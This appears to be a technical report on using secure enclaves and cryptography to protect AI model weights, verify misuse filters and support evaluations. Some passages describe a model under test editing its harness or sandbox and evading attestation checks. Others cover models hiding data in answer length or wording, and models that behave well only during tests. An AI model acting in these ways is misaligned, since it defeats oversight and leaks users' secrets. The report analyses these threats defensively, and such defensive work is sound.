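When a chipmaker learns that someone has extracted a chip's key, it can revoke the chip's certificate, and brokers will then reject the chip's reports. This restores trust in the remaining chips, but a thief who uses a stolen key only once, to obtain the weights, may never be detected.

A firmware update changes a processor's attestation keys, so keys stolen earlier stop working once brokers require the new version. But a host that still has its device can extract the new key too. If the root seed of a Milan processor has leaked, the thief can compute the new key without touching the machine again.

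### Proof of location

Since no patch is available, several projects try to establish where a chip is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses each processor's permanent identification number. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for that number, and a verifier checks that the number in the attestation report matches. A thief who extracts a key from a server at home fails the check because that server's number has no certificate. The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

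Intel and AMD have similar schemes. Intel's scheme lets any owner of a machine vouch for it but works only on Intel processors. AMD's scheme ties a machine to a cloud company that has registered with AMD. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead has the cloud company vouch for a separate security chip linked to the enclave. This is slower, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds per report, and adds another component that could have flaws.

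These schemes address the worst consequence of a stolen key, which is that one broken processor anywhere endangers every model. An owner could get much of the same benefit by recording the identification numbers of the data centre's processors and GPUs at installation and telling the broker to accept no others. Chuang and colleagues also recommend such lists. The list has to include the GPUs because otherwise a listed processor could present a report from an unlisted GPU.

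A certificate identifies the organisation responsible for a machine but doesn't show whether that organisation behaves well. Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the endorsed machines and leaves the organisation to manage that risk. In the invented case, the organisation is the host. Its certificate would confirm that the model runs in the host's data centre, but the owner is worried that someone there will open the server. Proof of location restores trust if the owner trusts the site. Otherwise, it only forces the host to attack its own registered machines instead of one bought elsewhere.

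### Guards and sealed boxes

If the host is the threat, guards help only if they answer to someone else. The owner or the institute could put the server in a locked cage with its own cameras and require one of its people to be present for repairs. These measures would make an attack harder and more likely to be caught, but someone could still bribe a guard or attack the hardware before delivery.

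A tamper-evident enclosure provides some of the same protection at lower cost. Its seal breaks when someone opens the server, which shows an inspector that there was tampering. But three minutes may be enough to take the key, and the inspector may not come for a month. An enclosure that erased its secrets when opened would be better, and some devices that banks use to store cryptographic keys work this way. Those devices are small and rarely need repair. An eight-GPU server gives off a lot of heat and needs new parts from time to time, so an enclosure of this kind would be much harder to build and would make the model inaccessible at every repair.

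If *K* is on a short lease, the broker can refuse to renew the lease when a seal reports over the network that it has broken, or when it stops reporting. This limits the damage from honest mistakes and clumsy attacks, but does not stop a thief who already has *K*.

### Chips from several vendors

Using enclaves from two vendors can make the weights more or less secure, depending on whether a thief has to break both vendors' enclaves or only one. Suppose that for each vendor, there is an independent 10% chance that a thief has a secret way to break its enclaves. The thief's chance of success is 1% if they have to break both, and 19% if breaking either is enough.

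On a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, breaking the protections of either chip can, in most cases, expose the weights.

The owner could split *K* into two shares, one held by a key broker on an Intel machine and the other by a broker on an AMD machine, so that a thief would have to break into both. It could protect the records of the parties' votes the same way. But the shares still have to come together in the enclave that runs the model, so a thief who fakes or opens that enclave gets all of *K*. Intel's and AMD's flaws aren't independent either, since TEE.fail used the same equipment and the same kind of weakness against both.

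### New hardware

De Meulemeester and Wilke name two remedies that would address the cause. One is stronger memory encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm, another chip designer, have abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the same package as the processor. This leaves no socket for a cheap device, but it limits how much memory a machine can have and prevents anyone from adding more later.

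GPUs already have built-in memory, but the processors that control them still use removable modules. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. An owner who sends weights to a distant data centre today therefore has to choose a host it trusts not to open the server.

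## What does an unbroken enclave still fail to guarantee?

If the chips have no flaws and nobody at the data centre ever opens the server, the owner and the safety institute know which program started in the enclave and that the host can't read its memory. They still don't know whether the program works properly, what its answers reveal, or where else the weights are.

### A matching hash can belong to a bad program

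A hash identifies a program but doesn't guarantee anything about its behaviour, a point that *Attestable Audit* traces back to work from 2004. Suppose the approved filter has a bug that makes it skip everything after the first 10,000 words of a request. Someone could paste a question about pathogens at the end of a novel, and the filter would miss it. The institute would still receive the value it expects, 05, because the machine is running the exact filter the institute approved.

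So somebody has to read the source code, and then confirm that the running program came from it. A reproducible build makes the second step possible. Ordinary builds differ slightly each time, because the tools insert the date, the name of the folder or a random label, or process files in a different order. Once the developers have removed these differences, anyone can rebuild the program and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. The institute, a university and a rival company could each do the check without trusting one another. (They would all miss a backdoor that a compromised compiler inserted into every copy.)

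Few projects let outsiders check that an enclave's program was built from its published source code. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) covers 115 enclave applications, 88 of which did not provide both the source code and an official program or measurement to compare it with. The researchers could reproduce the measurements of only ten of the other 27, and for three of those ten they needed unpublished information from the developers. Most of the sample came from a public list of open-source SGX projects, so it may not represent large commercial services, but open-source projects should find reproducibility easier than companies that keep their code secret. Only one of the 12 developers the researchers interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

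Cloud companies add their own closed layers. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, users of Microsoft's attestation service can't reproduce its measurement because the code is closed. They can only compare the measurement with a value that Microsoft supplies.

### When the code is a trade secret

The owner in the invented case may refuse to publish the program that runs the model, because it may contain years of work on making the model run faster. Google had the same difficulty in the Gemini test. The owner could show the code to a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers.

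*Attestable Audit* proposes using two more enclaves, a builder and an auditor, whose own software is public. In the toy example, the program that runs the model had the measurement 18. Say its secret source code has the hash 31. The check then works like this:

1. The owner puts the source code into the auditor, which runs agreed tests and signs a statement that source 31 passed them.
2. The owner puts the same code into the builder, which compiles it and signs a statement that source 31 produces program 18.
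3. The data centre's enclave attests that it is running program 18.
4. The institute checks all three signatures and sees that the numbers match. It never sees the code.

The real statements also include a hash of the build settings, so the owner can't test the code with one set of options and compile it with another.

This moves the trust to the builder and the auditor, so outsiders have to be able to check them. *Kettle* (2026), a builder of this kind, makes its own releases reproducible for this reason. An owner who extracted an attestation key from any accepted chip could still forge both statements.

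The audit is also limited by its tests. A tool that feeds a program random inputs can find no faults during the run, but this doesn't prove that the program has none. An owner could also run 20 different audits and show the institute only the one that passed, so the institute should choose the tests itself, in advance. The prototype runs a checker for common security mistakes on Python code inside Intel SGX, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on the software behind a large model.

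### Public release logs

Rebuilding doesn't show that everyone gets the same program. A company could give reviewers a clean version and serve a compromised one to a single customer. A public log of releases makes this harder.

WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries in AMD and NVIDIA enclaves. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026), Meta submits the hash of each release to a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare. The log accepts additions but no deletions, and users' phones won't connect to an enclave if its software isn't listed. Approvals for the operating system expire after weeks, and approvals for models expire after months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours.

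Eligible researchers can obtain the listed programs, though Meta may hold one back, typically for up to 90 days, while a supplier fixes a security flaw. The models and system prompts stay private. Meta notes that the log is a simple list without the linked hashes (a Merkle tree) that let outsiders detect a rewritten history. Meta and Cloudflare could therefore work together to rewrite the log undetected.

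A log mainly deters misconduct, because it preserves evidence that someone may examine later. That works for a messaging service, whose operator has a reputation to protect. It works less well for closed weights, because one bad release could leak them, and finding its log entry a month later wouldn't bring them back. In the invented case, the key broker could refuse any version that had not been in the log for two weeks, which would give reviewers time to object. An urgent fix would then need an exception, which the institute should have to approve.

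### What the WhatsApp audit found

Everything that can affect the program has to be in the measurement, or the program has to treat it as hostile. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to check Private Processing before its launch, and six consultants spent 12 person-weeks on the main review in February 2025. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe 28 problems, eight of them of high severity:

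| Problem | What an insider at Meta could have done | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up settings outside the measurement | Load malicious code into the enclave | Fixed |
| Tables describing the hardware outside the measurement | Add a fake device that reads and changes the enclave's memory | Fixed |
| No nonce in attestation reports | Break one enclave, then reuse its report and keys indefinitely | Fixed |
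| Firmware's version number not checked against AMD's certificate | Run old, vulnerable firmware that claims to be new | Fixed |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | Connect an unprotected GPU | Fixed |
| Phones accepted entries from test logs | Register a malicious version where nobody was looking | Fixed |
| Reports not tied to Meta's own machines | Use a chip after extracting its key | Partly fixed |
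| Builds not reproducible | Hide a backdoor in a finished program | Partly fixed |

The gap in the first row was a single settings file, which the enclave read after the hardware had taken its measurement. The Linux setting LD_PRELOAD names extra code to load before a program starts. An insider could have added this setting to the file to run malicious code inside an enclave with a valid attestation. Meta now allows only a fixed set of settings and limits each value to 50 harmless characters.

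For the last row, Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer who alters the start-up program so that it compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The program would look the same in normal use, but finding a malicious file that matches those four bytes would take about four billion attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. At the time of the review, someone at Meta compiled this program by hand, so the change could have gone unnoticed even inside the company. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each part comes from, but outsiders still could not rebuild the whole system after these fixes.

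*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) states that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, given the two rows marked "partly fixed". Of the 28 problems in total, Meta fixed 16, partly fixed four, and did not fix the other eight, which the auditors considered minor.

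One of those eight could matter more to a safety institute than to WhatsApp. Meta's hash of a folder of private files, such as prompts or model weights, covered the files' contents in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names themselves. Suppose a filter in the invented case reads its cut-off scores from two files:

| | First file | Second file | Hash of the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | pathogens: 0.5 | spam: 0.9 | *H*(*H*(0.5) ‖ *H*(0.9)) |
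| Altered | old: 0.5 | pathogens: 0.9 | *H*(*H*(0.5) ‖ *H*(0.9)) |

The hash is the same, but the filter now blocks a question about pathogens only if the question scores above 0.9. The auditors recommended packing the folder into a single file that preserves the file names, and hashing that file. Meta replied that its private files can't contain code that runs in the enclave and that its internal controls limit the risk. Its point about code addresses the worry about malicious code but not an altered cut-off, which isn't code.

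Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the problems if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves. An institute could ask for such tests before it signs. For example, it could try to start the model with an extra setting, then with an expired approval, then with a renamed file, and require all three attempts to fail.

### Changes after the start

A launch measurement describes the enclave at one moment, so it doesn't record changes that someone makes later.

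This is a problem for Trask and colleagues' speculation that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its own weights, sandbox or harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its commands). Suppose a model under test has found a way to run commands in the enclave, whose register holds the approved value 05.

If the model changes the running harness in memory, the register stays at 05, and an attestation report with a new nonce would still look right.

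If the model edits the harness's file and restarts it, the outcome depends on the operating system. Linux has an optional feature that hashes files as programs open them and adds each hash to a register. If the edited file's hash is 44, joining 05 and 44 gives 0544, which leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. A verifier that requests a new report would see 59 and know that something had changed. But the register only records the change, so if nobody requests a report until Monday, the model can run the edited harness all weekend.

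The launch measurement may not include weights that arrive after the enclave has started, as Gemini's did. Even a hash taken as they load won't reflect later changes to the copy in the GPU's memory.

The claim is therefore wrong for ordinary attestation, though engineers could build something closer to it.

They would need software that checks each program before it runs and blocks any that isn't on the approved list. *PS-UIE* (2026) proposes such a check for ordinary programs in confidential virtual machines. Its design runs the checking software at a separate privilege level and produces evidence that a remote party can verify. They would also need a short lease on the key, so that a wrong value or a missing report stops the model within minutes. The software that enforces the lease must be out of the model's reach, and the model's tools would be safer in a separate enclave.

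None of this reliably catches a change made directly in memory, but restarting the enclave from the measured image removes it. Meta regularly restarts all of its enclaves. Testers of a model with strong hacking skills could restart the enclave after every task, although reloading a large model takes a minute or more each time.

### What the answers give away

The enclave has to let answers out. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties that distrust each other, requires them to declare every outgoing channel in advance and blocks all others. But it does not restrict the meaning of what passes through a permitted channel.

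The length of an encrypted answer can reveal information about the user's message. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to write much longer answers whenever a message contains certain words. The extra characters could be invisible to the user, but someone watching the network could identify everyone who had used those words. Meta considered the risk low and left it unresolved. The remedies are to limit the length of answers and to pad them with meaningless data so that answers of different lengths look alike.

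A malicious program could also hide secrets in the wording of its answers. If it conveyed one bit in every ten tokens by choosing between synonyms, a 500-token answer would carry 50 bits. As with slow leaks through side channels, the danger is to the key. At 100,000 answers a day, leaking a trillion-byte model would take more than 4,000 years, but leaking *K* would take only six answers. No practical quota can prevent that, so the program that decrypts the weights should erase *K* before the model answers anything, and the program that writes the answers should never have access to it.

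Customers can also learn about a model by asking it questions, even if all the software works as intended. Suppose a secret formula multiplies a number by *a* and adds *b*. If 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 8, then *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, so two questions are enough to reveal the whole formula. A language model is far more complicated, but its last step is often almost this simple. It uses multiplication and addition to turn a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

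Say there are 8,000 internal numbers and 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 scores is then a mixture of the same 8,000 basic lists. A user who collects a little more than 8,000 varied lists can work out how many internal numbers there are, which the owner may want to keep secret, and reconstruct the last layer in an equivalent form. This method can't recover the earlier layers, because they don't just multiply and add. The owner can prevent it by sending only the chosen tokens.

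Imitation is harder to prevent because it needs only ordinary answers. Someone can collect the model's answers to many questions and train another model to respond the same way. This doesn't recover the weights. The copy's quality depends on the starting model and the task. A copy that answers only questions about kidney disease needs far fewer examples than one that can do everything the original can.

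A quota slows this down. With a limit of 100 questions a day, one account can collect 36,500 answers in a year. But 200 accounts working together can collect a million in 50 days, so the owner also needs a limit for each organisation. The customers in the invented case already legitimately receive 100,000 answers a day. If they pooled these, they would have a million in ten days, and no quota could prevent that without stopping normal use.

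Software inside the enclave could also look for accounts whose questions seem designed to cover a subject systematically, though it will make mistakes, as the misuse filter does. A contract can forbid customers from training models on the answers, but the enclave can't enforce this rule.

### Other copies of the weights

Attestation covers one copy of the model and can't show that no other copy exists. Gloria Z compares AI models with nuclear materials and notes that anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them and carry them across a border.

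The other copy could be on the same server. A host with readable weights from elsewhere could run them in a second virtual machine without a filter. The first enclave couldn't detect this, because enclaves can't inspect each other. The key broker wouldn't help either, since the second copy doesn't need *K*. Finding such a copy would require accounting for all the computation in the data centre, a much larger task than checking one enclave.

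A contract with inspections and penalties is probably the best remedy available today for the owner's own copies of the weights. The owner could go further and do the last stage of training inside an enclave under joint control, so that the finished weights never exist in readable form outside one. Training would then take longer, and the owner would still have the version from before the last stage, which may be nearly as capable and have fewer safeguards.

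### The off switch

An enclave can't guarantee that the service keeps running, because the host can always switch the enclave off. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this among the risks its design doesn't cover.

Even if the enclave is unbroken, the data centre can threaten to switch the model off unless it gets a higher fee. A second data centre with its own approved machines would weaken that threat but give thieves another building to attack, so the owner has to weigh reliability against the risk of theft. For a hospital that uses the model, a smaller backup model on its own computers may help more than a penalty clause.

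### A sealed model can still be unsafe

An enclave can prove that the approved model recommended a dose to a doctor, but not that the dose was right. A model that has learned to flatter its users or to behave well only during tests will still do so inside an enclave.

An unbroken enclave would not catch the length trick that Hess and colleagues describe, because the model itself is the malicious component. Once the institute approves the hash of the model's weights, every later report will match it. Testers may never try the words that trigger the long answers, but testing before approval is still the best available remedy. The institute should repeat the tests whenever the weights or system prompt change, and it should be able to withdraw its approval if users report something the tests missed.

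### The manufacturer as a certifier

All these checks assume that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA certify only genuine chips. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a hardware key can produce valid reports for any measurement without the chip. A manufacturer, or a government that can compel one, could therefore obtain *K* the same way as a thief with a stolen attestation key.

The manufacturer would risk its whole business by doing this, and nothing suggests that any of the three has. That should satisfy most companies, but it may not satisfy a government that thinks the manufacturer's home country wants the weights.

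The parties can make a false certificate harder to use by recording each chip's certificate, as well as its identification number, in the list of accepted chips that guards against stolen keys. Meta similarly publishes a hash of each AMD processor's certificate in the Cloudflare log for WhatsApp. But a manufacturer that had kept a copy of a chip's own secret could still sign as that chip.

Gloria Z thinks this problem has no settled solution. She mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny random variations in the silicon, so nobody has to generate a key and burn it into the chip. She is also hopeful about open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which is already in some Chromebooks. Outsiders can inspect such a design, but they still need to know that the factory followed it.

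### The assurances in one table

The table assumes that the parties have taken the precautions described above.

| Property | What supports it | Whom one must still trust | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host can't read the weights in use | Memory encryption and the GPU's protected mode | The chipmakers, and the host not to open the server | A physical attack, or a flaw in the software inside |
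| The agreed software started | Measured boot and attestation | The chipmakers' certificates, and whoever supplied the expected values | A false certificate, or a setting outside the measurement |
| The program came from the reviewed source code | A reproducible build, or a build in an attested enclave | The compiler, and one honest rebuilder or the builder's hardware | A backdoor in the compiler, or a forged report from the builder |
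| The program does what the parties agreed | Source review, agreed audits and tests with faulty inputs | The reviewers | A bug or backdoor that they missed |
| Everyone gets the same version | A public release log | The log's operator, and someone to examine the entries | Collusion between the operator and the developer |
| The software hasn't changed since the start | Checks on each program, short leases and regular restarts | The operating system's kernel | A change made directly in memory |
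| Answers don't give the model away | No raw scores, padding and quotas | Customers not to pool their answers | Patient collection of ordinary answers |
| No other copy is in use | Contracts and inspections | The model owner, and anyone else who has had the weights | One readable copy |
| The service stays available | A second host and penalty clauses | The hosts | A power switch or a blocked network |
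| The model is safe and honest | Tests before approval, filters and withdrawal of approval | The evaluators | Behaviour that the tests didn't trigger |

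## Would contracts, guarded facilities or pure cryptography do better?

Parties that use an enclave must trust the chipmaker, and usually must also trust the host not to open the server. They could instead rely on a contract with the model's owner, a guarded room, or one of three cryptographic methods.

### A contract with the owner

In the simplest arrangement, users query the model through the owner's API, and the owner promises by contract not to keep their requests. The contract can also cover rules that no software can check, and a court can award damages for a breach.

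Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that this arrangement protects the owner much better than the evaluator. They describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each party needs something that the other wants to keep secret. For example, an evaluator may want the model's probabilities for each possible next token, which could reveal part of the model's design. The owner may want to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, which could mean reading the evaluator's secret questions.

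Some developers offer "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this option or whether anyone could verify it. ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on their reasoning benchmark using only a "semi-private" set of questions, and held back the fully private set. Test methods may need protection too. Some Volkswagen cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and a developer who knows an evaluator's method could similarly tune a model to it.

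One argument for letting a model's owner watch an evaluation is that the owner could help the evaluator. After an outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the evaluator find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring much of the same benefit and keep them independent.

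They suggest comprehensive legal agreements, rather than technology, to let evaluators see token probabilities. They also suggest a body that accredits evaluators and a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. Based on the 2024 rehearsal, they consider enclaves promising but immature. The intermediary would need no new technology, but both sides would have to find someone they trust with all their secrets.

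### A guarded room

The owner and the safety institute could meet in a room without a network connection and use a server that both have inspected. The owner would bring the weights, the institute would bring its questions, and nobody could bring a phone. Afterwards they would switch the server off and shred its disks together. This prevents copying without relying on a chipmaker's certificates, but a transmitter that the inspectors missed would defeat it. Beers and Toner list secure facilities among the current approaches that are difficult to scale, along with lengthy legal agreements and limits on what researchers may ask.

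*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) combines physical, technical and legal safeguards. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support and contributions from 39 experts. The framework covers independent evaluators of closed models, but not regulators.

The framework lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for seven risks. Enclaves appear under only two, theft of the model and accidental exposure. For the others, it relies on measures such as vetting evaluators, sharing information only with people who need it, cancelling access on a fixed date, and agreeing how soon an evaluator must report a dangerous discovery. That seems sensible, since an enclave can't stop an evaluator from keeping an old password or publishing a method for getting past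 a filter.

But Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, so an evaluator who distrusts the developer can check little for itself. They also list no controls against tampering with the model, although they rate permission to change its weights as the riskiest kind of access. An institute worried about changes to a filter would have to add its own controls.

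### Three kinds of cryptography

In secure multi-party computation, the parties split every secret number into shares and compute on the shares. This example uses arithmetic modulo 17, like the earlier key-splitting example. The owner splits a weight, 7, into 15 and 9, since 15 + 9 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. A customer splits an input, 4, into 10 and 11. One server gets 15 and 10, the other gets 9 and 11, and neither can work out the weight or the input. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares. The results are 8 and 3, which add up to 11, the same as 7 + 4. Multiplication is harder because the product includes terms such as 15 × 11, whose factors are on different servers, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages. A language model needs billions of multiplications for every token, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026)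 attributes a large part of the method's overhead to communication.

This hides the weights and the inputs from both servers as long as they don't pool their shares. Many systems, including *FuseFSS* (2026), also assume that the servers follow the instructions, and offer no proven protection if one doesn't. But each server can refuse to run a program it hasn't approved, so the method can prevent a forbidden use.

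Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read. In a toy version, the customer's secret key is 13, and she hides the number 4 by sending 13 × 4 = 52. The server multiplies this by its weight, 3, and returns 156. She divides by 13 and gets 12, which is 3 × 4. Anyone could break this toy version, so real schemes add random noise. They allow only a limited number of multiplications before a slow step that refreshes the ciphertext. They also can't directly compute some functions that language models use, such as exponentials, so engineers approximate these with additions and multiplications.

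Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) hides the prompt and the answer from the server, but usually not the weights. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server holds the weights in readable form. The paper also assumes that the server runs the agreed model, because the encryption doesn't prove this. A server could still apply a misuse filter by computing an encrypted verdict of 1 or 0 and multiplying the answer by it, so that a blocked request returned only zeros. But the server wouldn't learn that it had blocked anything, so it couldn't suspend the account.

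A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. Whoever runs the model then writes the whole calculation as equations and proves that they hold. The verifier checks the equations at random points. Suppose a cheat claims that *x*² + 3*x* and *x*² + 2*x* + 4 are the same formula. The two are equal only when *x* is 4, so a verifier who picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 catches the cheat 99.9% of the time. Real proofs use much larger ranges, and random masks keep the checked values from revealing the weights.

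Such a proof shows that the committed model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. *zkGPT* aims to use these proofs to expose providers that secretly substitute a smaller model to save money. The verifier doesn't have to trust a chipmaker or the party that made the proof. But that party needs the weights and the prompt in readable form, and the proof can only reveal that a rule was broken, not prevent it. A doctor can reject an answer that arrives without proof that the filter ran, but someone who wants help with a pathogen will accept it.

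| Method | What it hides | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Can it prevent a forbidden use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a contract | Weights, from users | Nothing | The owner | Only if the owner blocks it |
| Guarded room | Each side's secrets, from the other | Which files both sides loaded, if they compare hashes | The guards and the inspectors | Yes, while the guards watch |
| Multi-party computation | Weights and inputs, from each server | Usually nothing | The servers not to collude | Yes, because a server can refuse |
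| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts and answers, from the server | Nothing | The server to run the right model and filter | Only if the server applies the filter |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, from the verifier | Which model gave the answer | Whoever runs the model, to keep the weights and prompts secret | No, it reveals the breach |
| Enclave | Weights and inputs, from the host | Which software started | The chipmakers, and the host not to open the server | Yes, if software can check the rule |

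*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that an enclave can both keep data secret and guard against tampering. The parties would have to combine cryptographic methods to get both protections without an enclave, and take on the overhead of each method.

### What the cryptography costs

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) measures the resources that proofs require for a model with 32 billion weights, and describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) compares FlashProve with ordinary inference.

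| Method | Model and hardware | Work and speed | Compared with ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (Fan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, one H100 | 128 tokens of input in 366 seconds | More than 3,600 times as long (rough estimate) |
| Proof that doesn't fully hide the weights (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times as long |
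| Proof that hides the weights (FlashProve) | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion), one H100 | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 71 to 93 times as long, per GPU, as an eight-GPU server takes to read the prompt |

The first ratio is an estimate because Fan and colleagues compare their system only with other encrypted ones. Their test involves about 2 trillion ordinary operations, and an H100 can do hundreds of trillions a second, so the test should take well under a tenth of a second without encryption. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B ran about six times faster on eight GPUs, and a similar gain would cut the 366 seconds to about a minute.

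Multi-party computation is similarly slow. *FESC* (2026) cites a paper on one system, PUMA, and that paper's title gives a time of five minutes for LLaMA-7B. *MOAI* (2026) used an input of only eight tokens to match PUMA's test.

Proofs have become much cheaper. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a whole inference on a model of that size with another system, zkLLM. (The paper's own method is much faster, but each proof includes some of the model's weights, which the owner of a closed model would hardly accept.)

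The newer systems have drawbacks too. Solberg had to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. He intends Sable for open models, because proofs of this kind would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve's proofs cover only one token by default.

Song objects that a proof about a whole-number version reveals little about the model customers normally use, because the two round differently and sometimes choose different words. His design instead checks random samples of the original model's calculation. But at its default setting, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song proved an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights in 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026)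 applied sampled proofs to a model with 70 billion weights, but only in one run.

Enclaves slow a model far less, by anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* called them "the only pragmatic solution" for protecting language models. FlashProve has since weakened that claim for customers who only want to know which model answered them. The claim still seems right for an owner who wants to hide the weights from a host while the model serves customers at normal speed.

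### Why not just trust the owner?

The case for a contract is strong when the owner runs its own model, because the weights don't need to be hidden from the host and lawyers can draft a no-logging clause in a day. An enclave requires a chipmaker's keys, firmware that nobody outside can inspect, and a key broker. Song adds that an enclave ties the service to particular chips and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Even when another company hosts the model, the owner has to trust it not to open the server, and so might as well trust it not to copy the weights.

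This last step doesn't account for the many leaks that involve no decision by the host. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure. They also mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone. Contracts couldn't undo either leak. An owner can reasonably trust a company not to attach a spying device to a server but still doubt that every engineer, backup program and subcontractor will handle a readable file correctly for years.

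Contracts are also weak against a host that breaks them on purpose. The owner has to discover the theft, prove it, and win in a court that the host obeys, and by then the weights may have been copied to many other machines. With an enclave, the host at least needs a technical attack to steal the weights.

The worry about chipmakers is only partly new, because an ordinary processor also handles readable weights and its manufacturer could already have built in a way to leak them. The enclave adds the risk of a forged attestation, which a list of accepted chips reduces. The critics are right, though, that a contract is usually enough when the service runs on the owner's own servers and the questions sent to it are of modest value.

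### Choosing for three situations

If the institute wants to ask the model 500 secret questions about pathogens just once, before it goes into service, a guarded room is the best choice, because the questions may be state secrets and the parties have to guard the server for only a day or two. If it plans to repeat the test for every new version, the travel and inspections become a burden, and an enclave on a cloud that the model's owner doesn't control is better.

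Homomorphic encryption could also work for a small model. If every question were multiple-choice and could be answered with one token, Fan and colleagues' system would take about 51 hours to answer them all on one H100, using a model with 8 billion weights. The model would stay on the owner's machine, and the owner would never see the questions. But the institute couldn't tell whether the owner had substituted a better-behaved model. Larger models would also take longer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need almost nine months.

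If the owner of the weights trusts the host of a continuing service not to open the server, an enclave and a contract together are better than either alone. The enclave guards against accidents, curious staff and unapproved changes to the filter. The contract covers what the enclave can't, such as other copies of the weights and the host's ability to shut the service down.

The institute could add zero-knowledge proofs as a spot check that doesn't rely on the chipmakers. It would send 100 test requests a day through ordinary accounts and later ask the owner to prove that the approved model wrote the answers. The owner could make the proofs on its own premises from its own copy of the weights, without any customer's data. If 1% of answers came from a different model, the institute would have a 63% chance of detecting it within a day and a 99.9% chance within a week.

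Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, 100 proofs a day would cost $6.40. Proving all 100,000 daily requests would cost $6,400 a day and keep about 107 GPUs busy around the clock. The service would have to run the whole-number version of the model. The proofs would also have to hide the weights fully, which would probably cost more. Otherwise, the weights could leak in about 200 days at 100 proofs a day.

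If the host is hostile, no method is both safe and fast enough. A host that opens the server can defeat an enclave, and a host that runs the model under homomorphic encryption or makes zero-knowledge proofs normally has the weights in readable form. Multi-party computation could work in principle, with the owner running one server and the data centre the other. The data centre would hold only shares of the weights and couldn't produce an answer without the owner's server. However, generating each token would take five minutes, which is too slow for a user such as a hospital.

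The owner should therefore keep the weights in its own country and serve the customers through an API. It can run the model in an enclave there, so that its staff can't easily read the customers' requests and the institute can check the filter. If the law forbids the customers from sending their data abroad, the owner should offer them a model whose weights it is willing to lose, or turn them down.

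## Could governments rely on enclaves to enforce agreements about AI models?

Governments could use enclaves to check a domestic developer, to let an ally run a protected model, or to verify a treaty with a rival. In the first two cases, an enclave can provide much of the assurance needed if the host isn't too determined to cheat. Verifying a treaty would also require evidence that nobody is running a forbidden model on another machine, which an enclave can't provide.

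### Three agreements and their likely cheats

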